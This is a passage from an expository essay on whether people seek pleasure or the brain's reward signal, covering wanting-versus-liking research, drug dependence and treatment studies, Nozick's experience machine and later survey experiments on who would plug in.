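Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012), in *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, reported a case in which a doctor controlled the current. The patient was a 33-year-old man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As the doctor raised the voltage, the man became happier. At the highest setting, the happiness overwhelmed him and his anxiety rose too. He accepted a moderate setting that left him feeling well. The next day, before going home, he asked for slightly more to be a little happier in the coming weeks, but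 the doctor refused.

He wanted more happiness than his treatment required, but not the most the device could produce. A hedonist can easily explain his choice if he disliked the top setting because it made him anxious. The woman's behaviour is harder for a hedonist to explain, unless we assume that she always pressed in an attempt to feel better.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, explains behaviour like hers differently, using the distinction between wanting and liking that he developed with Terry Robinson. Wanting and liking usually go together, so to separate them, an experimenter has to measure enjoyment without relying on how hard the animal works for a reward.

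Berridge studies how rats react to tastes by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar water, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human babies react in much the same way. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reported destroying almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube to keep them from starving, yet sugar still made them lick their lips as often as before. In a later experiment, mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly, but showed no more expressions like lip-licking when they tasted it. Tiny doses of opioid-like drugs in certain small areas of the brain do increase these expressions.

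In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, Margules and Olds (1962) found that whenever stimulation through an electrode in this region made a rat eat, the rat would also press a lever at a high rate for more stimulation. The current apparently makes rats want food more without making them like it more. Berridge and Valenstein tested whether it makes food taste better in 1991 by filming rats' faces during stimulation that made them eat. The rats licked their lips no more than usual, and some showed more signs of disgust. This experiment did not test whether the current feels good in its own right, which would be an obvious explanation for the lever pressing.

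Some evidence from people is similar. Pallikaras and Shizgal cite studies in which depressed patients rated sugar solutions about as pleasant as healthy people did, although such patients put less effort into getting rewards. Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005), in *Cocaine craving, euphoria, and self-administration*, gave cocaine users a drink that temporarily reduces the brain's production of dopamine. The users then craved cocaine less but found it just as pleasant. They also took as much of it, which counts against the view that dopamine-based wanting keeps people taking drugs.

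Berridge's case is weakest where he infers feelings from facial expressions. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected from the brainstem still lick their lips at sugar, as do babies born without most of their forebrain. The expressions might therefore be reflexes. Berridge replies that forebrain activity changes them, and that they also change with hunger and illness, as enjoyment does. Still, he puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measured reaction, and leaves open whether a rat consciously feels anything. Wanting also involves more than dopamine. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that current in the medial forebrain bundle mainly excites fibres that do not carry dopamine, and that these fibres affect the pursuit of reward by a separate route.

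Even given these objections, we can't infer intense pleasure from rapid pressing. A rat's rate depends on how much effort the lever takes, how fast the animal can move, and what the current does for it. The urge to press may also come partly from the last pulse. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe thirsty rats that could choose between water and stimulation. Soon after some free stimulation they chose more of it, but after a longer delay they chose the water. If each pulse produces a strong desire for another, a rat could press thousands of times an hour without enjoying it very much.

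B-19 did report pleasure, and we can't rule out that he felt a great deal of it. But Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach have questioned whether his electrode really caused intense enjoyment, because so much of what he described was an urge to press again and to have sex. On their interpretation, he and the woman with the dial might both have kept stimulating themselves because great pleasure always seemed about to come.

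### How many drug users become dependent

Addictive drugs act on the same circuits. Cocaine blocks neurons from reabsorbing the dopamine they release, and heroin triggers dopamine release by acting on opioid receptors. If people reliably wanted the reward signal for its own sake, we might expect most people who try these drugs to keep taking them.

Two large American surveys give an idea of how many people who use a drug become dependent on it. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants*, looked at people aged 15 to 54 who had ever used a substance and counted how many had at some point been dependent on it. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used a later survey to estimate users' lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

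| Substance | Dependent by the time of the survey (Anthony and colleagues) | Estimated lifetime chance (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The two tobacco figures differ so much partly because the later survey largely left out people who had tried only a few cigarettes. Tobacco also shows that the risk of dependence does not simply depend on how intense the pleasure is, since few people would say a cigarette is more enjoyable than heroin.

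For every other drug in the table, most users never became dependent. But these people had chosen to try the drug and could usually choose how often to take it, so we cannot infer from the figures what would happen if everyone had easy access. The figures also predate the spread of fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, through the American drug supply. The absolute numbers are still large. Howard, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging neuromodulation treatments for opioid and stimulant use disorders* that over 45 million people in the United States currently meet the criteria for a substance use disorder, and that drugs and alcohol directly cause more than 200,000 deaths a year.

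Only about 2% of Americans have ever tried heroin. Law, price and fear of addiction help explain why. A person's reasons for refusing a first dose are separate from the drug's effects on her once she has taken it.

### Soldiers who came home

The Vietnam War exposed a much broader group of people to heroin, which was cheap there and so pure that soldiers could smoke it. Robins, Davis and Nurco (1974), in *How Permanent Was Vietnam Drug Addiction?*, interviewed men who had returned to the United States in September 1971. Almost half of the army's enlisted men had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth had become dependent. So more than 40% of those who tried these drugs became dependent, roughly twice the share among heroin users in the civilian survey. When the drug was easy to get and there was little else to enjoy, its rewarding effects seem to have controlled the behaviour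 of many people who would probably never have touched heroin at home.

Only about 5% of the men who had been dependent in Vietnam became dependent again during their first year back. About 12% did so within three years, although around half of the men used heroin again at some point in that time. Most had no treatment beyond the detoxification the army required before they could fly home.

The veterans may never have cared very much about the reward itself and been glad to return to families and jobs. Heroin at home was also weaker, more expensive and harder to find, and the men had left behind the places and companions they associated with it. If learned value attaches to such cues, they would have had fewer triggers for craving. Both explanations count against the idea that exposure permanently turns most people into seekers of direct reward. They differ on whether the veterans turned heroin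 down because they preferred something else or because they no longer craved it much.

### When there is something else to choose

In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to intravenous heroin or cocaine for 30 days. In that time, 36% of the heroin group and 90% of the cocaine group died. Taken alone, this result suggests that an animal with direct access to reward will pursue it to the point of death.

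In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press a lever for heroin or methamphetamine, then let them choose between that lever and one that opened a door to another rat for a minute. The rats chose company on the great majority of trials, even if they had met the researchers' criteria for addiction. However, when the researchers delayed the door's opening or punished the social choice with a foot shock, many rats went back to the drug. Their preference for company was strong but could be outweighed, as can rats' preference for brain stimulation.

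A defender of reward maximisation could reply that company produced more reward than the drug, and perhaps it did. In that case, the drug was not the superior source of reward that makes wireheading seem irresistible, and an animal could avoid it without any special resistance to reward. If the drug produced more reward, the rats were not maximising reward. To decide between these possibilities, we would need a measure of total reward that does not depend on what the rats chose, and no one has such a measure.

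Clinics offer people an alternative too. In *contingency management*, patients receive cash or vouchers each time a urine test shows no drug. Howard and colleagues cite an analysis of many treatments for cocaine use disorder, in which this was the only type that increased the chance of a negative test, raising the odds by a factor of 2.13. If 30 in 100 tests would otherwise have been negative, about 48 would be negative with the treatment. Someone who can give up a dose for a voucher is not acting under an irresistible compulsion. Still, in one of the largest trials fewer than 20% of participants became abstinent, so a modest payment was not enough to get most of them to give up cocaine.

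Medicines for opioid dependence offer a sharper test of whether people chase direct reward. Naltrexone blocks the receptors that heroin acts on, so a person who keeps taking it has little to gain from heroin. Methadone activates the same receptors, but slowly and for a long time, and it reduces craving. Howard and colleagues report that patients are most likely to stay on methadone and least likely to stay on naltrexone. This may be because methadone supplies some direct reward while naltrexone blocks it. It may also be because naltrexone does little about craving and requires a period of abstinence before the first dose, and because patients on methadone are often trying to keep a job or a family.

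Dependent users may therefore badly want one particular drug without wanting reward itself. They often keep taking it after the enjoyment has faded and the rest of their life has become worse, which is a poor way to maximise either pleasure or the brain's reward signal over a lifetime. A person who wanted the signal itself should be just as interested in any other source of it, and should welcome an electrode that could provide more.

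Some people with severe addictions have agreed to have electrodes implanted in their brains in the hope of wanting the drug less. Howard and colleagues describe a small trial in which surgeons implanted them in the nucleus accumbens of four people with opioid use disorder for whom other treatments had failed. The device delivers continuous current, and one leading theory is that this partly silences the region instead of exciting it. Two of the patients stopped using drugs completely, one cut down, and the fourth had the device removed after failing to follow the trial's requirements. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the current was responsible.

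## The experience machine argument

Electrodes and drugs are a poor test of whether people want only pleasure, because they have obvious drawbacks that a hedonist can use to explain why people avoid them. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device without these drawbacks and asked whether we would use it.

The passage comes from Nozick's book on political philosophy, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The philosopher Fred Feldman points out in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) that it is only four paragraphs long and looks like a digression, though it may now be the most discussed part of the book. Nozick's immediate concern was animals, and he argued that if something other than experience matters to people, we can't assume that an animal's feelings are the only limit on what we may do to it.

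### Two versions of the machine

In the 1974 version, the user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. The electrodes make her think and feel that she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. She picks her experiences in advance from a large library based on other people's lives, and every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. While she is in the tank, she believes everything is really happening. Nozick asks whether we should plug in for life.

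Nozick changed the offer in 1989. The user now enters once, for life, and forgets that she entered, so knowing that a machine produced her pleasures cannot spoil them. If she likes uncertainty, she can have the machine choose at random among experiences she has approved. Removing the breaks makes the test cleaner, because a hedonist could also have turned down the 1974 offer on the grounds that coming out every two years would be depressing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, some people who turned it down gave that reason.

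Both versions let everyone else plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people. In the 1974 version Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines, while in the 1989 version friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines.

In the later version, Nozick also changes the question to whether a life in the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best. He allows that a short visit might be enjoyable or instructive, and he isn't asking whether the machine is better than a life of torture. He still thinks experience matters, and remarks in *The examined life* (1989) that we would not plug into an anaesthetising machine either.

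### Nozick's reasons for refusing

His first reason is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Often we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. A climber who wants to reach a summit would presumably not be satisfied with a convincing memory of standing on it.

Nozick's second reason for not plugging in is that we want to be a certain sort of person. He claims that there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the tank for a long time is courageous, kind or witty, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Whether he is right depends on how the machine works. If it plays its user a fixed recording, she decides nothing, and it is hard to see how she could be brave. But Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, suggests a machine that improves the options its user seems to have and lets her choose between them. If she runs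 into what she takes to be a burning house to save a child, she seems to be brave, even though there is no fire.

Thirdly, the machine confines its user to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality. Nozick thinks this explains why people disagree so strongly about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality. This reason will do little to persuade readers who doubt that a deeper reality exists.

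He then imagines further machines that supply what the first one lacks. A *transformation machine* turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so the experience machine must lack something besides being the right sort of person. A *result machine* produces in the real world any result its user would have produced. Nozick is disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, when perhaps we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality. This objection is less convincing for the result machine. The mother whose son is missing after an earthquake would surely use one without hesitation, because she wants him to be safe and doesn't much care who rescues him.

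### Two conclusions from one refusal

Philosophers have used the machine to argue for two conclusions, one about what people want and one about what is good for them. The argument about what people want goes like this:

1. If a person ultimately wants only her own pleasure, and believes that the machine would give her far more of it than her ordinary life, she will want to plug in.
2. Some people believe this about the machine and do not want to plug in.
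3. So those people ultimately want something besides their own pleasure.

The experience machine argument is directed against psychological hedonism. Because psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone, one sincere refusal to plug in, by someone who accepts Nozick's description of the machine, would refute it. The refusal would not refute egoism, since an egoist could count contact with reality as part of the refuser's own good.

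Hedonists can question both premises. People who want only pleasure may still pursue it badly, as they do when they avoid the dentist, and may be put off by the unpleasant thought of climbing into the tank. Nozick replies that a few moments of distress are trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss. Silverstein, who defends a form of hedonism in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), adds that anyone who feels this distress already wants more than artificial experiences. Hedonists can question the second premise because a person may say she accepts the description of the machine while still expecting it to fail, so Silverstein suggests letting her try it first.

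The second argument is about well-being, and Bramble states it roughly as follows:

1. If only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, then plugging in would be best for her.
2. Plugging in would not be best for her.
3. So pleasure and pain are not the only things that make her life go better or worse.

This argument applies to prudential hedonism and to any other view on which only experience counts, including views that don't equate good experience with pleasure. Kraut (2024), who defends one such view, discusses the machine together with an imaginary oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives so long that its total well-being supposedly exceeds that of the best human life. Someone who finds this absurd can say that human experience is richer than the oyster's, but that doesn't answer Nozick's argument, because his machine can supply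 the richer experience too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a refusal to plug in doesn't prove the second premise. Silverstein traces the difficulty to the word "matters". Nozick's claim that reality matters to us may mean that we care about it, or that having it makes our lives better. Nearly everyone wants to be rich, but it doesn't follow that a life without wealth is a bad one. Wealth is a means to other things, but Silverstein gives a similar example of something people want for its own sake. He imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them in this way. The smokers don't enjoy smoking, and they refuse a cure. It would be strange to conclude that smoking is good for them.

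In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) gives a less far-fetched example, her own reluctance to plug in. She would refuse because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, and hearing that they will be fine without her would not comfort her much. She suspects that knowing is good for her, but she is fairly sure she would want to know even if it were not.

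Bramble thinks that Nozick asks us to imagine the choice because this makes it vivid to us that plugging in would not be best for us, and that he never meant to infer what is good for us from what we would choose. Feldman reads the 1974 passage as being only about what people value. Nozick's later text supports Bramble, since he writes there that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. If Bramble is right, the argument also challenges the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Some people would happily plug in, and on that view they would be better off in the machine, but Bramble reports that we tend to feel they are making a mistake.

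The argument can start from people's refusal to plug in or from their judgement that plugging in would not be best. Either is a fact about people's minds, from which we need to reach a claim about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests doing this by an *inference to the best explanation*. The proposed explanation is that so many people care about reality because contact with it really is good for them. The strength of this inference depends on whether people would refuse, and would judge as they do, even if hedonism were true.

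People might refuse the machine because they find the tank repulsive, or because they prefer the life they have to any new one (status quo bias). They might also refuse because they already believe that hedonism is false, and that belief could be mistaken. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, suggests that people are weighing gains and losses, so their answers are not intuitions about what is valuable.

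Nozick tries to exclude some of these explanations by stipulation, but telling readers to ignore a worry doesn't ensure that they do. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, argues that we have to imagine concrete details that would make the worry irrelevant. A reader worried about the machine's safety, for instance, might imagine that her grandparents spent decades in one without a fault. Rawlette thinks that doing this may make our feelings about the machine less negative. She also doubts that our first reactions reveal what is valuable in itself, because we can't see where they come from and may not find out by thinking harder about them.

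### A desire that pleasure produced

Silverstein tries to explain where these reactions come from. He takes from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton the idea that desires grow stronger when they lead to happiness and weaker when they lead to unhappiness. For example, Silverstein might take up philosophy because he enjoys it and, after years of enjoyment, want to do it for its own sake.

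He combines this with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it. If that is right, experience will gradually weaken the desire for happiness alone and strengthen desires for things such as friendship and independence. Deception usually leads to suffering, so people also come to want to stay in touch with reality. Losing touch with reality in the experience machine would make them happier, but their desires developed in a world where it almost never does. On this account, people would recoil from the machine even if only happiness were good for them.

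This does not save psychological hedonism. People desire contact with reality itself, even though happiness causes that desire. Silverstein grants that Nozick has shown that we care about more than our experiences, and says he would go on studying philosophy even if it stopped making him happy. He wouldn't go on indefinitely, because repeated unpleasant experiences would eventually wear the desire away, as Garson's reinforcement hedonism predicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Silverstein to claim that people refuse the machine to maximise their pleasure, and objects that this assumes psychological hedonism, but his paper doesn't need that assumption.

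Silverstein's account is more effective against the argument about well-being, because it offers another explanation of why people care about reality. Bramble finds it incomplete because it explains how a person comes to want contact with reality for herself, but not why she judges it good for people in general. He finds it very intuitive that plugging in would not be best, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. He also asks which intuitions about well-being we can still trust. If past reward makes our desire for reality suspect, it isn't obvious why our desire for happiness should be exempt.

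Silverstein argues that, since all our desires "point towards" happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing that is good for us. But they point to happiness as their source, and many of them are desires for other things. The philosopher Roger Crisp has suggested that early humans who valued honesty and real accomplishment survived and reproduced more successfully. If the source of our desires settled what is good for us, Crisp's suggestion would let us conclude that having descendants is what is good for us, which few people would accept.

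### Who would be in the tank?

Other critics doubt that hedonism implies that people should plug into the machine. If plugging in would kill the user and leave someone else in her body, she would get no pleasure from it, so a hedonist would have good reason to refuse.

Bramble considers whether erasing a person's memory of deciding to plug in might end one stream of consciousness and start another, but he rejects this as an explanation of our intuitions. If someone else plugs her in while she is asleep, there is no memory of a decision to erase, yet being plugged in still doesn't seem best for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more serious worry from the philosopher Christopher Belshaw. A person who knows that she is nothing special will find it odd when she suddenly rushes up mountains and rivals Proust as a novelist. To stop her from noticing, the machine would have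 to change much more than one memory, perhaps so much that she would no longer be the same person.

The Encyclopedia replies that Nozick's story implicitly assumes that the person who plugs in survives. This seems too quick, since Belshaw's point is that survival and astonishing success may be incompatible. A more modest programme would be a better test. Suppose the machine gives an ordinary accountant the same life with better luck, in which her back stops hurting and her sister moves to the same town. She needn't forget who she is to believe this. A hedonist still has to say that she should plug in, but many people would presumably still refuse on her behalf.

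Feldman has also proposed a form of hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being when the thing she is pleased about is true. On this view, pleasures in the machine add less, so plugging in may not be best. The proposal fits most people's intuitions, but it gives up the idea that only how a life feels from the inside can make it better or worse.

### Two lives that feel the same

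Many of these difficulties come from asking people to leave a life they already have. Crisp avoids this by comparing two complete lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. Hawkins retells his example with twin girls. Molly lives a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Neuropsychologists take Polly away just after birth and connect her to a machine that gives her every experience Molly has. Polly also dies content at 100, without ever learning the truth. Prudential hedonism implies that the two lives were equally good for the twins, so it is false if Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly.

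Nobody in this story makes a choice, so fear of malfunction and attachment to one's present life are irrelevant. The machine also doesn't have to erase anyone's past. A critic of hedonism needs to show only that Polly's life was not quite as good as Molly's. The critic can still accept that Polly's life was better than most real ones, and can agree with Hawkins's students, who often object that a homeless orphan with no prospects might do well to plug in. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, also prefers to compare lives that feel the same, and concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

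The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that we are making a moral judgement. A person who really writes novels and makes discoveries, unlike her twin in the machine, contributes something to the world, so we may admire her life more even if it was no better for her. To test this, suppose the real twin is an amateur astronomer who lives alone, discovers a comet and burns her notebooks before she dies. If her life still seems better than her twin's, her contribution to the world can't be the reason, but our admiration for her achievement still could be. Silverstein argues that we may be unable to separate judgements about how admirable or how fully human a life is from our judgements of well-being. The philosopher James Griffin disagrees. He insists that he prefers contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, but he gives no argument for this.

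Another problem is that Molly's life offers contact with reality and is just as pleasant as Polly's. Someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should still pick Molly's life, because she loses nothing if hedonism is true and gains something if it isn't. We therefore learn almost nothing from her choice about whether she is a hedonist. We would learn more by making Polly's life steadily more pleasant and seeing when the person choosing changes her mind. Bramble has a different reservation. He finds it much easier to believe that two lives that feel identical are equally good than that it would be best for someone to leave her life halfway through and plug in. By removing the distractions, Crisp may also have removed much of what made people object to the machine.

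The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the same comparison without a machine. He imagines a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In a second version, they are all deceiving him for their own gain. He never finds out, so the two lives feel the same and contain the same amount of pleasure. Most people think the first life is better. Nozick used a similar case in 1989, when he asked whether we would wish our children a very satisfying life that depended entirely on deceptions they would never detect.

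Kagan's case is easy to imagine, but our anger at the family may affect how we judge the life of the man they deceived. We could replace him with a mathematician who dies proud of her greatest proof, which contains an error that every reader honestly missed. Nobody has wronged her, so if her life still seems to have gone slightly worse than she thought, anger at deceivers can't be the whole explanation.

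Hawkins points out at least two reasons why such a life might be worse. The facts may not be as the person wanted, or she may not know the facts. These usually go together, but for the mother whose son is missing, one can occur without the other. The table shows which outcomes are good for her if only one thing counts.

| Outcome | If only experience counts | If only getting what she wants counts | If only knowledge counts |
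|---|---|---|---|
| He lives and she knows it | Good | Good | Good |
| He lives but she believes he died | Bad | Good | Bad |
| He dies but she believes he lives | Good | Bad | Bad |
| He dies and she knows it | Bad | Bad | Good |

Her choice is between the second and third outcomes. If only experience counts, the false comfort is better for her. If only knowledge counts, she does equally badly either way. Of the three views, only the view that she benefits from getting what she wants makes the rescue better for her. But knowledge can hardly be all that counts, because then the last row would be as good for her as the first. Hawkins expects many plausible theories to combine several of these goods.

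### Refusal and the brain's reward signal

Nozick described his machine by how life in it would feel and did not discuss the brain's reward signal. A person who turns down a lifetime of bliss has not necessarily turned down a lifetime of that signal, since wanting and liking can occur separately. To test the claim that people maximise the signal, we would have to stipulate that the machine also delivers as much of it as possible and that the person believes this. If she still refused, she would not be choosing like a reward optimiser, at least on this occasion.

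Even then, past reward could have produced her refusal. On Byrnes's theory, the thought of climbing into the tank would have negative valence because she had learned to associate bad outcomes with leaving her friends and being fooled. Silverstein explains the desire for reality in much the same way, except that the desire is trained by happiness rather than reward.

We can also infer little from her refusal about what she would want after some time in the machine. Suppose that someone plugs her into the 1974 version against her will, and she comes out after two years to choose again. The machine will have been training her all that time, but because she did not know about the tank while she was in it, she would have learned to value mainly the people and places she seemed to encounter. She might well ask to go back in, perhaps because she missed her friends there.

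## What people choose in experience machine studies

Nozick presumed, without surveying people, that most would refuse to plug in, and for more than thirty years philosophers largely agreed with him based on their own reactions. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) lists 28 authors who treated the thought experiment as a decisive refutation of hedonism or similar views.

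Since about 2010, several researchers have surveyed people about the experience machine. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine, and Basil Smith asked a more varied group a similar question. Weijers also surveyed students, and later American adults, whose answers he presented in workshop slides (Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*). Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about pills as well as a machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, described a machine that was no more pleasant than real life, and Inglis described one that produced pure pleasure without a virtual world.

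| Study and sample | What participants considered | Share favouring the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010: 24 students | You are already in a machine and know nothing about your real life | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010: 24 students | The same, but in reality you are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010: 24 students | The same, but in reality you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
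| De Brigard, 2010: students | The same, but your real life is nothing like your life so far | 59% |
| Smith, 2011: mixed group in two countries | Similar, with more stress on starting life anew | 71% |
| Weijers, 2014: 79 students | Nozick's 1974 machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014: 77 students | A stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine | 55% |
| Rowland, 2017: 81 online workers | The same stranger, equally happy either way | 10% |
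| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | A short version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | A pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | A pill that improves overall functioning | 89% |
| Weijers, 2018: 140 American adults | A permanent place in a machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018: 101 American adults | The same, after all your family and friends have plugged in | 68% |
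| Inglis, 2021: at a Chinese university | A future in which every sentient being has constant pure pleasure | 5.3% |

The share of people favouring the machine ranges from about 5% to 87% and depends heavily on the wording. Comparing answers to different wordings gives some insight into people's reasons.

### Why people refuse Nozick's machine

In August 2012, Weijers surveyed four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios, made a choice and gave a reason. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

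Many people who refused the machine gave reasons that departed from the thought experiment as described. Philosophers call it *imaginative resistance* when someone rejects part of what a story stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine will break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found this in 34% of those who refused. He classed another 10% as having overactive imaginations, because they added features that Nozick never mentioned or exaggerated the ones he did. The Encyclopedia questions that second category because it includes people who found the machine unnatural, and Nozick himself objected that the machine is artificial.

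If we exclude all of these answers anyway, and assume that no one falls into both categories, about 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so 74% still prefer reality. Even this figure may be too low, since some of the 13 who accepted may also have misread the story. Weijers also concedes that the reasons people write down may not be the ones that led to their choice.

Guido Löhr found imaginative failures of one kind or the other in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of the lay people who did. One philosopher wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than lay people when they answered several versions of the question. Similar failures appear in published work. Bramble argued in 2016 that the machine would fail to provide the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was too primitive at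 conversation and facial expression. This may have been true of the technology of the time, but Nozick stipulates that the machine can provide the experience of loving someone and being loved in return.

### Kolber's reversal

Even when people accept every detail of the story, refusing to plug in preserves the life they already have as well as their contact with reality. Their refusal may therefore come from *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are.

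*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) reviews some of the evidence that this bias is common. In one experiment, students who filled out a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and could then swap it for the other for free. Chance alone should have left about half of them with the item they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. In a field study of electricity customers, some had a reliable but expensive supply and others had a cheaper one that failed more often. Around 60% of each group preferred the arrangement they already had, and only 6% wanted the other group's. Other explanations are possible for both results, but psychologists generally accept that the bias is real, and that people give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain.

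In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed a way to check whether people's answers depend on their starting point. He asked whether they would leave an experience machine to which they were already connected, rather than whether they would enter one. Leaving means gaining reality and losing much pleasure, so the choice is between the same two goods as in Nozick's question, and only the starting point differs.

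Someone who cares more about reality than pleasure will refuse to get into the machine and will get out if she is already inside, while someone who wants only pleasure will get in and stay in. If a person would refuse both to get in and to get out, her choice depends on where she starts, which suggests status quo bias. Judging by Weijers's students, about 84% of people should choose to leave if this bias has no influence.

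Suppose that people split evenly when asked whether to leave the machine. This would suggest that part of the 84% was due to status quo bias, and it would weaken any argument that relies on nearly everyone valuing reality. It would still count against psychological hedonism, because a pure pleasure-maximiser should stay as long as she believes the machine is more pleasant than reality. Status quo bias could not explain why half the group left, since it would favour staying.

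The bias is also hard for a psychological hedonist to use as a defence in the original version. A student who turns down bliss because she irrationally clings to her present life is not maximising her pleasure. At best, the hedonist can say that she is trying to maximise it and that fear of loss distorts her judgement, but this has to be shown. The bias is more useful to a prudential hedonist, who only has to explain why people would refuse something that would be good for them.

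### What De Brigard's students chose

De Brigard put a version of the reversed question to 72 students in three groups of 24. All of them imagined learning from a reliable source that the life they knew was produced by a machine. Among students told nothing about their life outside, 54% said they would leave. The figure was 13% among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they would have a life of wealth in Monaco.

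The 13% is the result for De Brigard's prison group alone, three students out of 24. Some summaries give it as his general result, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which presents it as a fall from the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. Someone can value reality highly and still not want to spend the rest of her life in prison for it, so this group's answers are weak evidence about status quo bias.

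The 54% is a fairer comparison with the 84% in Weijers's survey. The 30-point gap is what we would expect if status quo bias had some influence. However, De Brigard did not give Nozick's own scenario to any of his students, so the comparison is between different people answering differently worded questions. His groups were also very small. The 54% represents 13 out of 24 students, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 72%.

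De Brigard's scenarios also differ from Kolber's question in that the machine has been producing the student's ordinary life, including its boredom and disappointment. A pure pleasure-maximiser who heard about the house in Monaco might well leave, expecting to be happier there. The students who chose to leave for Monaco may therefore have wanted reality, pleasure or both. Those who chose to stay are harder for a hedonist to explain, since they seem to have turned down both reality and a good chance of more pleasure, though some may have doubted that money would make them happy.

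The group with no information about life outside is more useful. Nothing in the story suggested that these students would be happier if they left, and they would lose everything familiar. A slim majority still chose to leave. Some may have been curious or assumed that a real life would be more enjoyable, but the simplest explanation is that many of them cared whether their lives were real.

### Losing the people in one's life

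Smith objected that De Brigard's scenario changed more than the starting point. A student who leaves the machine also loses everyone she knows and has to start again among strangers. Nozick's scenario doesn't make clear whether the person who plugs in loses her relationships in the same way. If students stayed for the sake of their friends, it would be wrong to call their preference irrational.

Smith also criticised De Brigard for using small, all-student groups and for reporting little about how he had run the surveys. Smith's own survey covered people of various backgrounds in two countries. In the version that most stressed having to build a new life, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of the students whom De Brigard had told that their real lives were nothing like their lives so far. Weijers thinks the two results are close enough to suggest that students are fairly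 representative, and he attributes most of the remaining difference to Smith's extra stress on starting anew. If Weijers is right about the difference, the prospect of losing one's present life and relationships explains some of the reluctance to leave, so he has partly conceded Smith's point.

Smith tried another version in which the real world contains copies of all the same people, so that nobody loses relationships by leaving. But as with a choice between Molly's life and Polly's, people give up nothing by choosing reality, so their choice doesn't show how much they care about it.

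Weijers tested the importance of relationships more directly in 2018, with adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He asked the first 140 to imagine that they had already tried a machine and were now offered a permanent place in it. Life inside would be vastly more enjoyable and free of illness. They would meet no real people, only enhanced versions of their favourite people and some new ones. When he asked what would be best for them, ignoring the effects on everyone else, 42% said that they should accept.

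A second group of 101 read the same offer, but were told that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, so the participants would never have contact with them again, whatever they chose. In this group, 68% said that they should accept. The increase of 26 percentage points suggests that much of the value people place on reality comes from the particular people in it. Yet 32% still thought it best to stay outside, in a less enjoyable life without anyone they loved. Concern for dependants can't easily explain this, since any dependants would already be in machines.

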